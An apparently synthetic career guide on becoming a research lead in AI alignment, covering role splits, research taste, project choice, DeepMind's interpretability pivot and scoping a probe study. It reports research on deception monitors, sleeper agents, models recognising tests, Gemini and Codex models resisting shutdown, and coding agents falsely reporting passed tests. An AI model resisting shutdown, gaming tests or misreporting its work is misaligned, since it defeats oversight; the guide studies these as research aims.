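# From individual contributor to research lead in AI alignment

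## What a research lead does

A research lead in AI alignment chooses research problems, turns them into projects, and is responsible for results that other people help produce. An individual contributor has no staff, and employers judge contributors mainly on their own research or engineering. Suppose a company wants to know whether a monitor (an AI model that reads another model's output and flags suspect passages) can detect deception. A lead decides whether the question is worth assigning four people for three months, given what else they could work on. A contributor assigned to the project collects deceptive and honest transcripts, runs the monitor on both sets, and counts the deceptions it catches and the false alarms it raises.

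### Where alignment research happens

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Much of it consists of experiments on existing language models. A theoretical branch uses proofs and conceptual arguments, often about systems that nobody has built yet.

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, employ many of the people who do this work. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have safety teams. A lead there can get a method into a product. For example, the duties in OpenAI's job posting for *Technical Lead, Safety Research* include putting new methods into the company's core model training.

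Research leads at non-profits have to persuade outsiders. FAR.AI, a research institute founded in 2022 that now has more than 40 staff, tells applicants in *Research Lead* (2026) that it measures success by whether AI labs and governments change how they act, not by publications, though it considers those useful. Its leads can also direct grants to outside researchers who extend their agenda.

In universities the lead is usually a professor, who also teaches and supervises graduate students. Governments have started to hire too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies the risks of advanced AI from within the civil service, and its researchers review frontier labs' safety claims and brief officials on their findings. Some people work alone on grants and choose their own research questions, but don't lead a team.

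### Leads and contributors

The usual terms come from Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), a career guide whose list of roles originated with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. Shah's *FAQ* (2021) used the terms "research lead" and "research helper". Organisations expect leads to add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and contributors mainly by executing projects quickly.

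Rogers-Smith adds that nobody can fully separate the two activities, and the monitor project shows why. The contributor has to decide whether a false statement the model made out of ignorance belongs in the deceptive set, and whether to investigate the odd finding that the monitor does worse on short transcripts. And a lead who has never built such a dataset has little idea whether three months is enough.

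The guide's list of skills reflects this overlap. A lead in experimental work needs strong research taste (the judgement behind open-ended research decisions), strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning, and moderate programming skill. A contributor needs the same skills, but with strong programming and moderate levels of the others. The guide says it distinguished the roles mainly because lead roles tended to go to people with PhDs, so the distinction described the job market of 2022 as well as the work. It has lasted, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours uses both terms in its *AI safety technical research*.

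Recent job postings require more judgement from contributors than "executing" suggests. OpenAI wants alignment researchers who can start from an ambiguous question about a model's behaviour, form a hypothesis, build and run the experiment, and decide what the evidence supports. Its separate posting for alignment scientists calls for people who can work without close daily supervision. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026), a posting for its Model Transparency team, assigns scientists to propose and design experiments and engineers to build tools, but invites applicants from anywhere between the two. In another of the institute's postings, research scientists have a contributor's title but do a lead's work, defining and leading research agendas.

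The roles still differ because a lead chooses a question that several other people will spend months working on, while a contributor mostly chooses her own next experiment.

### Four jobs under one title

"Research lead" often covers four jobs that call for different abilities.

**Setting direction** means choosing the problem, explaining why to work on it and saying what would count as progress. OpenAI asks its technical lead to set long-range goals and milestones for new research directions and to develop hard evaluations that track progress. In the monitor example, the reason might be that the company plans to rely on monitors for its next release and does not know how often they fail.

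**Running a project** means turning that reason into work that four people can do, by deciding who builds the dataset, what has to be ready by week four, and which result would justify stopping early.

**Mentoring** means improving another person's research. For example, if a contributor reports that a monitor caught 95% of the deceptions, a good mentor asks whether the deceptive transcripts were longer than the honest ones, and leaves the contributor to find out.

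**Managing staff** covers hiring, feedback, pay, promotion and workload. This includes noticing when someone on the team has worked every weekend since the project began.

Employers combine these duties in very different ways. FAR.AI's lead sets an agenda, grows and leads a team, coaches junior members and still writes code, though an engineering co-lead can share the work of running the team. Palisade Research, a non-profit that informs policymakers about AI risks, has one person, its *Research Lead*, guide the direction, mentor the researchers, do hands-on engineering and represent the work to outsiders. OpenAI's technical lead sets strategy and personally drives exploratory research, and the posting lists no staff management.

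On the AI Security Institute's alignment team, Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving leads the research, while the person hired through the job listing *Research Manager* (2025) recruits and manages a group that includes complexity theorists, game theorists and machine-learning scientists. The manager still needs to understand the science, so the institute asked for hands-on experience with language models and broad knowledge of approaches to alignment.

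Anthropic has given the clearest reason for separating research direction from staff management. Its interpretability teams, which study the internal workings of language models, need leadership in research, engineering, project management and people management. Anthropic wrote in the job posting *Team Manager, Interpretability* (2024) that one person cannot sustain all four on larger teams, so it prefers to pair a technical lead with a team manager. By default the manager handles people and projects, though Anthropic has seen other splits succeed. A later posting, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, calls the manager's partner an "individual contributor research lead", which implies someone who sets direction without managing staff. But Anthropic has also used the title "research lead" for a job in model evaluation that includes leading and mentoring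 a small team directly.

Fellowships, in which junior researchers spend some months on a project under a mentor, divide the work differently again. MATS, for example, takes more than 100 fellows and 50 mentors in each cohort, and many of the mentors have full-time jobs at places like Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Programme staff handle the applications. According to MATS's *Senior Research Manager* posting, research managers make sure that fellows reach their milestones and develop professionally. Anthropic likewise put a programme lead in charge of operations and support for its own fellows, so that the researchers mentoring them don't also have to run the programme.

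The table shows a typical division of labour in each setting. It is based largely on job postings, which describe what employers intend, and daily practice is probably messier.

| Job | Fellowship | Small non-profit | Frontier lab team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting direction | Mentor | Research lead, often the founder | Research lead |
| Running a project | Fellow, with help from a research manager | Research lead | Research lead and manager together |
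| Mentoring | Mentor on the research, research manager on wider growth | Research lead | Research lead and manager |
| Managing staff | Programme staff select and support fellows; the mentor is not their employer | Research lead or a founder | Manager |

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

A scheme from MATS that often comes up in discussions of who should lead describes types of people, rather than work as the four jobs do. After 31 anonymous interviews with senior figures in the field, yams, Jones and colleagues set out three types in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024).

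Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments and open up new directions. They can usually design and run experiments, but they choose which ones to run based on a worked-out theoretical picture. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris are among the examples. Iterators are strong experimentalists who build fast feedback loops for themselves and their collaborators. Ethan Perez is the central example. Early on, an Iterator may work on a problem because someone said it was useful, but many become choosier and more ambitious with experience. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but their strengths are communication and managing people and projects, and they raise the output of those around them.

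Connectors set new directions. Iterators are suited to running projects, and an experienced Iterator can also set direction within an existing agenda. Amplifiers manage staff and are often good at the organisational side of projects too. Different types suit different parts of mentoring. Telling a junior researcher that her experiment cannot answer her question takes a Connector's or Iterator's grasp of the subject, but an Amplifier may be better at helping her plan a career or recover from a failed project.

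The fit is loose, and the scheme's originators acknowledge that abilities converge with experience and that senior researchers are often impossible to classify. For example, yams and colleagues list Chris Olah as an Iterator, but Rogers-Smith names him beside Christiano as a model of someone who set a good and novel research agenda, which sounds like a Connector. Anthropic calls him the research lead of its interpretability team. The types are more useful for asking which of the four jobs a particular person will find hard.

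They also help explain why the jobs separate as an organisation grows. Most small safety organisations form around the ideas of one Connector, who needs people to carry out those ideas and has little use for a second visionary. The founders can usually handle the management themselves. According to the people MATS interviewed, they can no longer do so at around 20 staff, and the organisation starts looking for Amplifiers. Academics had more use for Connectors than labs or small organisations did, partly because they value research that connects today's models to older ideas about artificial intelligence.

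Several interviewees at growing organisations went further and said that vision and taste seem to conflict with collaborative skills such as compromise. This is the impression of a handful of hiring managers, and selection could produce it even if the traits don't conflict. Organisations rarely hire people who are weak at both, so among the people they do meet, those who are strong in one will tend to look weaker in the other. The cause may not matter much for hiring, because a founder who keeps meeting people with only one of these strengths will split the role either way.

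### Why the step is a change of kind

Moving from contributor to lead changes what counts as doing the job well, even if both roles need the same skills in different amounts. It is therefore a bigger change than ordinary seniority, which brings more taste, more knowledge, and a bigger project. An employer can fairly call a contributor's work excellent even if the question was not worth asking. But a lead who picked that question has failed at the main part of the job, however clean the experiments were.

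The most visible difference between a research lead and an individual contributor is the size of their decisions. A contributor who picks a poor experiment typically loses some days, but a lead who puts four people on a poor project for three months loses a person-year. At the level where the AI Security Institute (AISI) expects most recruits to its Model Transparency team to start, that comes to between £85,000 and £95,000 in pay, before pensions and computing. The larger loss is the other work those four people could have done. The most senior leads make decisions that affect many more people. In 2025, AISI advertised for a research director who would help decide which questions matter most across a technical staff of 100.

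Feedback also slows down, and this is harder to get used to. A strong Iterator works by testing guesses quickly. The contributor on the monitor project knows by the evening whether her code ran, and within a week or two whether the monitor catches anything. The lead may wait until the end of the project to learn whether the question was a good one, and even then may not get a clear answer. A failed monitor might be a wasted quarter or the most useful thing the company learned that year. FAR.AI warns applicants that they will lead projects with "unclear markers of progress or success", and it judges its own success by changes in how labs and governments act, which could take years to appear. Theoretical work may offer no test at all, which is why Rogers-Smith sets the bar for taste highest there. OpenAI asks its technical lead to build evaluations for new directions, which is one way to create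 some of the missing feedback.

A lead also depends on other people. A contributor who falls behind can work late, but a lead whose project falls behind has to find out why someone else is stuck, and doing that person's work solves the problem once at most. FAR.AI describes the role as a poor fit for those who prefer solo research, and wants leads to have a research direction strong enough that other excellent researchers would choose to build it too. Contributors rarely face this demand, because an experiment can succeed without anyone else joining it.

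It is also hard to tell from a shared result whose judgement produced it. In a later round of interviews, from the end of 2025, organisations told John Teichman of MATS that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who executes well under close supervision. The fellow may not know either. If the mentor chose the question, trimmed the plan and spotted the confound, a good paper is weak evidence that the fellow could have done those things alone.

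## Choosing problems and setting an agenda

A junior researcher whose mentor has always picked the question will have to pick it herself once she leads, which takes research taste. *Research Taste*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses the term more broadly in the series of posts that opens with *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), applying it to any research decision that has no obvious right answer and no quick way to check it.

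On the monitor project, one such decision was whether to study monitors at all, and another was whether to follow up the poor results on short transcripts. Nanda uses one name for both because he thinks getting better at one kind of judgement often helps with the rest.

### What taste consists of

Nanda breaks taste into intuition, a conceptual framework, a strategic picture and conviction. Intuition is the quick feeling that a result is exciting or that a line of work is a dead end. This is what most people mean by taste, and it grows slowly as a researcher sees how more projects turn out. A conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of how the systems work and what each technique can show, which lets a researcher check an intuition or explain it to someone else. The strategic picture is a sense of which problems matter, what others have tried and what would count as new. Conviction keeps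 a researcher working after a bad week.

Suppose the contributor on the monitor project notices the weak results on short transcripts and feels that they matter. Using her framework, she can find a dull explanation, that short transcripts give the monitor less to read. She can also use it to devise a check, which is to pick short transcripts in which the deception is plain to a human reader and see whether the monitor still misses it. Given the strategic picture, even the dull explanation might be important if most of what the company's product writes is short. If the first check is inconclusive, she needs some conviction to run a second.

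Conviction causes the most trouble, because people usually become sure of their ideas well before their intuitions are good. Nanda says he often mentors people who start out far too attached to a flawed idea, and that watching a few exciting ideas fail helps them a lot. He recommends acting with confidence from day to day, but regularly stepping back to ask whether that confidence is still justified.

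### How people learn it

Research taste is slow to learn because it can take months to find out whether a project was a good choice, while an experiment gives feedback in hours or days. A researcher who finishes two experiments a week and a project every three months sees about a hundred experimental results a year but only four project outcomes, each of which is harder to interpret. Nanda therefore tells beginners to work first on the skills with quick feedback and to rely on a mentor's judgement when choosing projects. He also warns that taste from another field often transfers badly.

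His training methods are meant to help researchers learn more from each of those few results. The simplest is to write down predictions. Before running the monitor, the contributor records that she expects it to catch 80% of the deceptions and to fail mostly on short transcripts, and explains why. Otherwise, almost any result will look roughly like what she expected.

A researcher can also **predict her mentor's answer**. Before asking whether to run experiment A or B, she predicts which one he will choose and why. If he picks the other, she has learned something in a minute that might have taken her a month alone. Nanda compares a mentor's answers to labelled training data, and solo research to slow trial and error.

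Then she should **paraphrase the mentor's reasoning** back to him and ask what she has missed, until he agrees with her version. Nanda counts this among his most effective ways of learning from people. If she understands that he chose experiment B because A can't separate deception from length, she can use that reasoning again on another project.

Finally, she should hold a post-mortem after each phase of a project. She compares what happened with what she wrote down and asks whether the difference came from luck, poor execution or a bad decision, because only a bad decision is evidence about her taste.

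Nanda bases these methods on his own experience of doing and supervising research, not on a comparison of people who did and didn't use them. They take so little effort that this may not matter much. But predicting a mentor's answers teaches a researcher to agree with the mentor, whose views on which projects are worthwhile come from the same slow feedback. A student has better reason to copy a mentor's views on confounds than his views on what the field will need in three years. Researchers can also practise on published papers, for instance by guessing the results before reading on, though journals and authors favour work that succeeded.

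### How little ten projects reveal

A researcher who writes down her predictions can score them. Suppose she gives each of ten project ideas an 80% chance of success, and five succeed. A common score is the mean squared error. For each idea, take the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), square it, and then average the squares. Each success costs (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and each failure costs (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64, so her score is

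(5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.34

Lower scores are better. If she had said 50% every time, which amounts to saying she didn't know, her average would have been 0.25 whatever happened. That is better than the average she got.

Always predicting 50% is still a bad habit, because anyone can score 0.25 that way without being able to tell a good idea from a bad one. If she had given 80% to the five ideas that worked and 20% to the five that failed, she would have scored 0.04. Taste in projects is mostly this ability to sort good ideas from bad ones, and a well-calibrated researcher also knows how reliably she can do it.

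Ten outcomes are better evidence of overconfidence than of taste. If her ideas really succeeded 80% of the time, she would get five or fewer successes out of ten only about 3% of the time, so she should lower her estimates. But the standard error of her success rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 0.16. If a colleague has seven successes out of ten, his rate is 0.20 higher, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.21, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

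At three months each, ten projects take two and a half years, and halving the standard error would take forty projects, or ten years. Real track records are less informative than this arithmetic implies, because projects differ in difficulty and people tend to decide afterwards what counted as success. Anyone who judges a lead's taste on two or three projects is mostly judging luck and the team's skill. Forecasts about single experiments accumulate faster, and fifty of them give a standard error of about 0.07, but they measure a different and easier kind of judgement.

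### A procedure for choosing a project

A lead learns slowly from project outcomes and so needs a way to reject bad projects before they start. Experienced researchers give advice that overlaps enough to put in order.

The lead begins by generating several candidate projects. In *How I select alignment research projects*, a 2024 interview with Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni, Ethan Perez of Anthropic described two ways of finding them. He works top-down when he starts from a problem he wants solved and looks for an approach, and bottom-up when he notices that a technique seems to work and pursues it, sometimes before he can say exactly what it is for. He tells his collaborators to play with every new model and capability as soon as it appears, because nobody has tried the easy experiments yet.

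For each candidate, the lead should ask what result would change what other people do. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (2023) includes a version of this test used by Dane Sherburn, a former MATS scholar. He imagines the possible results and checks whether any of them would change his mind, or whether he already knows what he will find. A lead has to apply the test to other people as well. If the company will delay its release if the monitor misses 30% of deceptions, but go ahead if it misses 2%, the project is worth running. If the company will ship the monitor either way, the project will take four people three months and nobody will use the result.

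The next consideration is tractability. Perez worries when one round of an experiment takes more than a day, because he can't run it overnight and read the result in the morning. He also worries when the first experiment needs a month of preparation. Some ideas are good enough to justify that much work, and he thinks training models on human feedback may have been one, but usually the lead should look for a simpler experiment that would give a similar answer.

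Even if a project is tractable, another group might do it better. Nanda's team keeps only projects that suit its particular skills, such as changing a model's internal activity directly or working out why a model behaved oddly. If another group is already working on something similar, Perez suggests talking with them for half an hour. In his experience, the two groups are almost always solving somewhat different problems and can both continue. If they are working on the same problem and the other group has made progress, he would join them or work on something else.

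The surviving ideas need criticism from outside the team. Perez writes a two-page document with the problem, the motivation, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. He sends it to people whose views on AI safety he respects and to others who know how hard the experiments are. The most useful reply is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely. He says people at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, are particularly good at giving this kind of criticism. Hearing it after perhaps a day spent on the document is less painful than hearing it in week ten of the project.

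The last step is a quick, small test. For the monitor project, that might mean running the monitor on fifty transcripts and reading every case it got wrong. In one of his projects, Perez was paying a data company to write test questions that would show whether models expressed a desire for power, and each batch took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get a language model to write the questions instead. By the end of the weekend he had working tests, and the method later produced hundreds. The result was so much more promising than his main project that he switched.

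That switch was easy because he had another project to move to. Perez thinks projects often get stuck making some progress but not enough, and that people stay because continuing is clearly somewhat useful. Comparing the project with a specific alternative is a harder test than asking whether it is useful at all. Having an alternative also makes leaving easier on morale, because people are moving to something they find more exciting.

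### Experiments and failure stories

Perez often runs a quick test before anything else. He once woke up with an idea for a question that might show whether a model knows when someone is testing it, tried it on some models, and only then wrote up a motivation and asked for comments. He had not studied the topic closely, but he knew other people thought it mattered. He admits he doesn't have especially strong intuitions about alignment.

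A commenter on the interview thought this approach would produce mediocre projects. The commenter argued that someone who starts from whatever is easy and already under discussion will publish reliably, but that somebody else would probably have done the same work anyway. Perez replied that the disagreement may depend on whether alignment research is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. If many people have discussed a question for years and nobody has turned it into an experiment, the person who does adds a lot. But the commenter's point is stronger now than it was in 2024, because more people work in the field and fewer easy experiments are left. Perez saw this happening too, and said he was choosing projects top-down more often as particular safety problems became urgent.

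He also cautions that junior researchers will probably do worse with a purely bottom-up approach unless a mentor gives them a good direction, and that experiments don't help when researchers are unsure what would be worth showing. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, spent a week just thinking about what kind of misaligned model the team should build before starting the project that became the sleeper agents paper, which found that safety training can fail to remove a model's hidden behaviour.

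In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano describes his theoretical work as alternating between thinking of a plausible algorithm for aligning an AI and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. For example, an algorithm might have people rate predicted outcomes and train an AI to choose the actions whose outcomes they rate highly. In the failure story, the AI finds an action that makes the outcome look good to the raters while something bad happens out of their sight.

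Christiano keeps adding detail to such a story. If he can show that the details contradict each other, he backtracks and tries another story. If he becomes convinced that the rest could be filled in consistently, he gives up on the algorithm and either looks for a new one or adds an assumption. The computer scientist Nancy Lynch has described approaching impossibility proofs in much the same way, working on one side until she got stuck and then on the other.

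Perez's and Christiano's methods both produce a quick reason to drop an idea, either an experimental result (Perez) or a coherent story of how the idea could fail (Christiano). Perez's results apply to the models he tested, and the next generation may behave differently. Christiano, by contrast, wants an algorithm that works whatever future AI looks like, so he can spend much of his time on simple or extreme cases, where a general solution should also work.

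Under Christiano's method, an algorithm can survive every failure story its inventor thinks of and then fail for a reason nobody imagined. His standard also rejects methods that have a conceivable failure but would have worked well enough in practice. He put the chance of finding a strategy that looks like it works at 25–50%, meaning one for which he and his colleagues can't come up with a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. A lead's choice of method depends on what the team doesn't know. If the team is unsure what models do, an afternoon with a model will settle more than a week of argument, but no experiment on a current model will show whether an approach could work even in principle.

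### From projects to an agenda

A research agenda is more than a set of well-chosen projects. It has to occupy several people for a year or more, including people the lead doesn't supervise, so it needs a stated goal, sub-problems that others can take up, and conditions for abandoning it.

A research goal should be specific enough to rule out some projects. "Make monitoring better" rules out almost nothing, but "find out how far a company can rely on monitors when it releases a model" rules out, for example, building a clever new monitor that is too expensive to run on every conversation.

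The lead then has to divide the goal into pieces that other people could start on. For monitors, one group could measure how often they miss deception, another could test whether a model can learn to evade them, and a third could study what human reviewers do with the flagged passages. A useful check is whether a competent stranger could start work from the description of a sub-problem and know when she had finished. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides up a whole field in this way, setting out the questions its contributors thought researchers should work on next. The contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and many other places.

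The conditions for abandoning an agenda are the hardest part to write, because even a good agenda may be unlikely to succeed. Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research published *Sparsify* in 2024 as an agenda for reverse-engineering neural networks. One commenter thought such highly ambitious work was a decent bet, but gave it only about a 5% chance of full success before AI greatly speeds up research, and perhaps 10% before AI makes human researchers obsolete. At those odds, most projects will disappoint even if the agenda is sound, so one failed project isn't enough reason to abandon it. But the lead can't wait until the final goal proves out of reach, since that could take a career.

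The remaining option is an intermediate result that the agenda predicts and that could fail to appear. If understanding a model's internals will be useful for safety, it should at some point help with a safety task more than methods that need fewer resources do. The lead can say in advance which task, and by when. Christiano limits the loss from failure in another way. If his search for an algorithm fails, he still expects to have found hard cases that others could use, meaning simple situations in which severe misalignment seems inevitable.

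### How Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its agenda

In late 2025, Nanda's team publicly gave up the main goal of its agenda, which was to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, explaining everything they do through the computations inside them. The team had spent much of 2024 on one technique, the sparse autoencoder. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each entry would correspond to a concept people could recognise, such as a city or an insult.

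The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the original activations while using few entries, and it found designs that did better on this measure. But perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and the team could not say how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. It therefore could not use the measure to decide when to stop. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the team published its change of plan, Nanda (2025) said that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

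The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. In a 2025 progress report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to use them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations that need little compute. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders, though its members disagreed about how much weight this single test deserved. Attempts to use autoencoders to make models forget specific knowledge also went poorly.

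Peer-reviewed work had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested autoencoders on several tasks where they had initially looked promising, such as finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, and found that simple methods got similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same group called its findings "substantially more negative" than those it had published a few months before. That is a good reason to test against strong baselines early. But the two sets of results are not fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

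Autoencoders and closely related tools did work well for finding things nobody had thought to look for. They revealed that models have internal signals for whether they recognise a person or place, and they helped researchers uncover a goal that others had deliberately hidden in a model. One outside study found them better at spotting personal information, although they did worse on its English-only data. The team concluded that autoencoders help when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but that researchers who do know should build a dataset and train a probe.

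The DeepMind team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Autoencoders did not beat this simple method. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the DeepMind team notes that the subtraction might itself have introduced the bad behaviour, but doubts that it did.

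### What the team dropped and what replaced it

The team first dropped the goal of complete reverse-engineering. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in September 2025, reported Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". The team also stopped treating reconstruction error as a measure of progress and began to require stronger justification for studying toy models and very small language models, whose quirks may not carry over to current systems.

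*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replaces the old goal with two targets for each project. A "North Star" is an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping future models from acting differently when someone tests them. A "proxy task" is something researchers can measure today, such as suppressing that behaviour in a current model. The team considers a proxy good if succeeding at it would convince them that they were closer to the North Star. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score well on a benchmark without meeting this standard.

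The team now chooses a problem before a method, and tries the simplest methods first. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they stopped there without analyzing its internals. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

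The new agenda also has a stopping rule, which the old one lacked. Researchers can follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, in a setting that is likely to matter. They then look for a proxy task that confirms they have found something. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once, and after that they should move on.

### Objections to the pragmatic agenda

The evaluation-awareness work doesn't fit the new method well. Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, not with a proxy task. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. Another of his projects, on the "assistant" character that chatbots adopt, ran for a month or two without a clear goal before it found anything. A strict two-week limit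 might have ended it. The DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group needs guardrails less because it has excellent taste and early access to new models, where there is nearly always something to find. That seems right, and it makes the rule most useful to leads who don't yet know how good their taste is.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that asking how each project will have an impact steers people away from the most important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Rohin Shah answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, which can substantially reduce the risk from AI. The examples of Newton and Darwin are weaker than they sound, because we rarely hear about the curious people who found nothing. But Shah's answer doesn't refute Ngo,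 since a few breakthroughs could matter more than all the incremental progress. The team accepts that Ngo might be right about this, and says its members disagree about how much undirected science to do.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal capacity, is the fullest defence of the old goal. Gao argues that a scheming model's behaviour may not reveal the scheming, and that researchers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working. He also argues that the ambitious programme does get feedback, because researchers can disable every part of a network outside the circuit they have identified and see whether the behaviour survives. A well-known circuit from 2022 for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group now explains behaviours of roughly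 similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though the comparison is imperfect because the group uses small models trained from scratch to be easy to interpret. Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests.

Critics in the comments doubted the goal. One wrote that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that if the aim is only to answer particular questions more reliably, it's hard to see how that differs from the pragmatic approach. A supporter of Gao's position replied that pragmatic methods may be limited in how far they can go, because using a signal from inside a model to correct it creates pressure on the model to hide that signal. The supporter thought a deeper understanding might be more robust to this problem.

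Gao's results limit the conclusions that the DeepMind evidence can support. The failures of 2024 and 2025 are good reason to stop using sparse autoencoders as detectors and to stop optimising reconstruction error. They provide much less evidence about reverse-engineering by other means, such as the circuits that Gao's group studies.

Other critics worry about the proxy tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, warns that the harder a team optimises a proxy, the more likely the work is to drift from the goal, a danger the DeepMind team had also raised. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) goes further, arguing that interpretability is resource-intensive, and that if projects have to beat less demanding methods that never look inside the model, the surviving projects will be those that improve a number, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The DeepMind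 team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. That works only as long as the lead keeps choosing such tasks when easier ones are available.

The team's advice to other researchers is less well supported than its decision about its own work. The team says the next person to enter the field should probably take the pragmatic approach, but that advice depends on how many people are already pursuing each approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it is pretty hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is really overcrowded.

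## Scoping and running a project

After choosing a question, a lead has to plan the project. Suppose the company in the monitor example also uses AI agents to write software, and each agent ends a task with a short report. Some reports contain false claims, such as that every test passed when the agent had skipped two. The lead wants to know whether a linear probe trained on the model's activations can detect when the agent knows its report is false. Her decisions in this hypothetical project draw on real research on probes.

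### Narrowing the question

The question "Do a model's activations reveal deception?" is too broad for a three-month project, and parts of it may have no clear answer. To test a detector, a team needs examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have these examples. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be following a reflex. A model told to play a secret service agent hiding a security breach may think it is writing fiction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that prompt with a description of its own ramrod posture. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they had so much trouble talking it out of the claim that they thought the prompt had changed its beliefs.

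A narrower target avoids some of these problems. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes are false, regardless of its intent. In most of their training examples, the model contradicts something earlier in the same transcript, so a labeller needs only the transcript. However, these probes don't target statements that are true but misleading. Smith and colleagues had also warned that a team still has to establish what the model believes.

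Agents' reports suit this approach because the transcript includes a log of which tests ran. But a false report might be an honest mistake if the agent missed a line in a long log. For one of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a question only if the model gave the same answer in all ten neutral runs. The lead can adapt this by showing the model the log, asking ten times which tests ran, and keeping a false report only if every answer is correct.

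She also needs to know what others have already shown. The same probes were very good at spotting agents pursuing a hidden side task, but the experimenters had instructed the agents to pursue it. A small team can usefully study whether probes also catch false reports that agents make without being told to.

### The one-page scope

The lead puts the plan on one page, so that people will reread it.

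| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | When a coding agent's report contains a claim the agent knows is false, can a probe on its activations flag the report? |
| Use | The company will run probes on all its agents if they catch more than text monitors of similar cost |
| Smallest result worth having | For one open-weight model, a reliable comparison of a probe and a text monitor on types of task absent from training, at one false alarm per 100 honest reports |
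| First experiment | In one week, hand-check 100 false and 100 honest reports and see whether a probe can separate them |
| People | The lead for two days a week, and three full-time contributors working on data, probes and baselines |
| Compute | One eight-GPU machine for 12 weeks, and $5,000 for text monitors |
| Dates | Week 1, signal check; weeks 2–3, dataset; weeks 4–8, main experiments; weeks 9–12, writing and any missing experiments |
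| Stop if | After week 1, the probe's AUROC is below 0.6; after week 3, two people labelling separately disagree on more than 5% of reports; after week 6, a text monitor that costs no more catches as many false reports |

The smallest result is a comparison, so it is useful whichever method performs better. "Show that probes detect false reports" would be a worse entry, because the team could succeed only if probes did detect them.

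AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false report gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With 100 reports of each kind, a probe that had learned nothing would score between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of tests, so 0.6 is a low threshold, but a probe is unlikely to reach it by luck.

The lead uses a different measure for the final comparison because detectors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at low false-alarm rates. On SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which agents have hidden side tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported an AUROC of 98.7% for their best probe and 97.7% for the strongest text monitor. But when they allowed each detector to flag 1% of innocent steps, one probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of the bad steps than a text monitor on the agent where the gap was widest. If the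 company's agents write 10,000 reports a day, almost all of them honest, then even at a 1% false-alarm rate someone would have to read about 100 wrongly flagged reports a day.

This choice affects the size of the dataset. With 100 honest reports, the 1% threshold would depend on a single one, so the main test set needs a couple of thousand.

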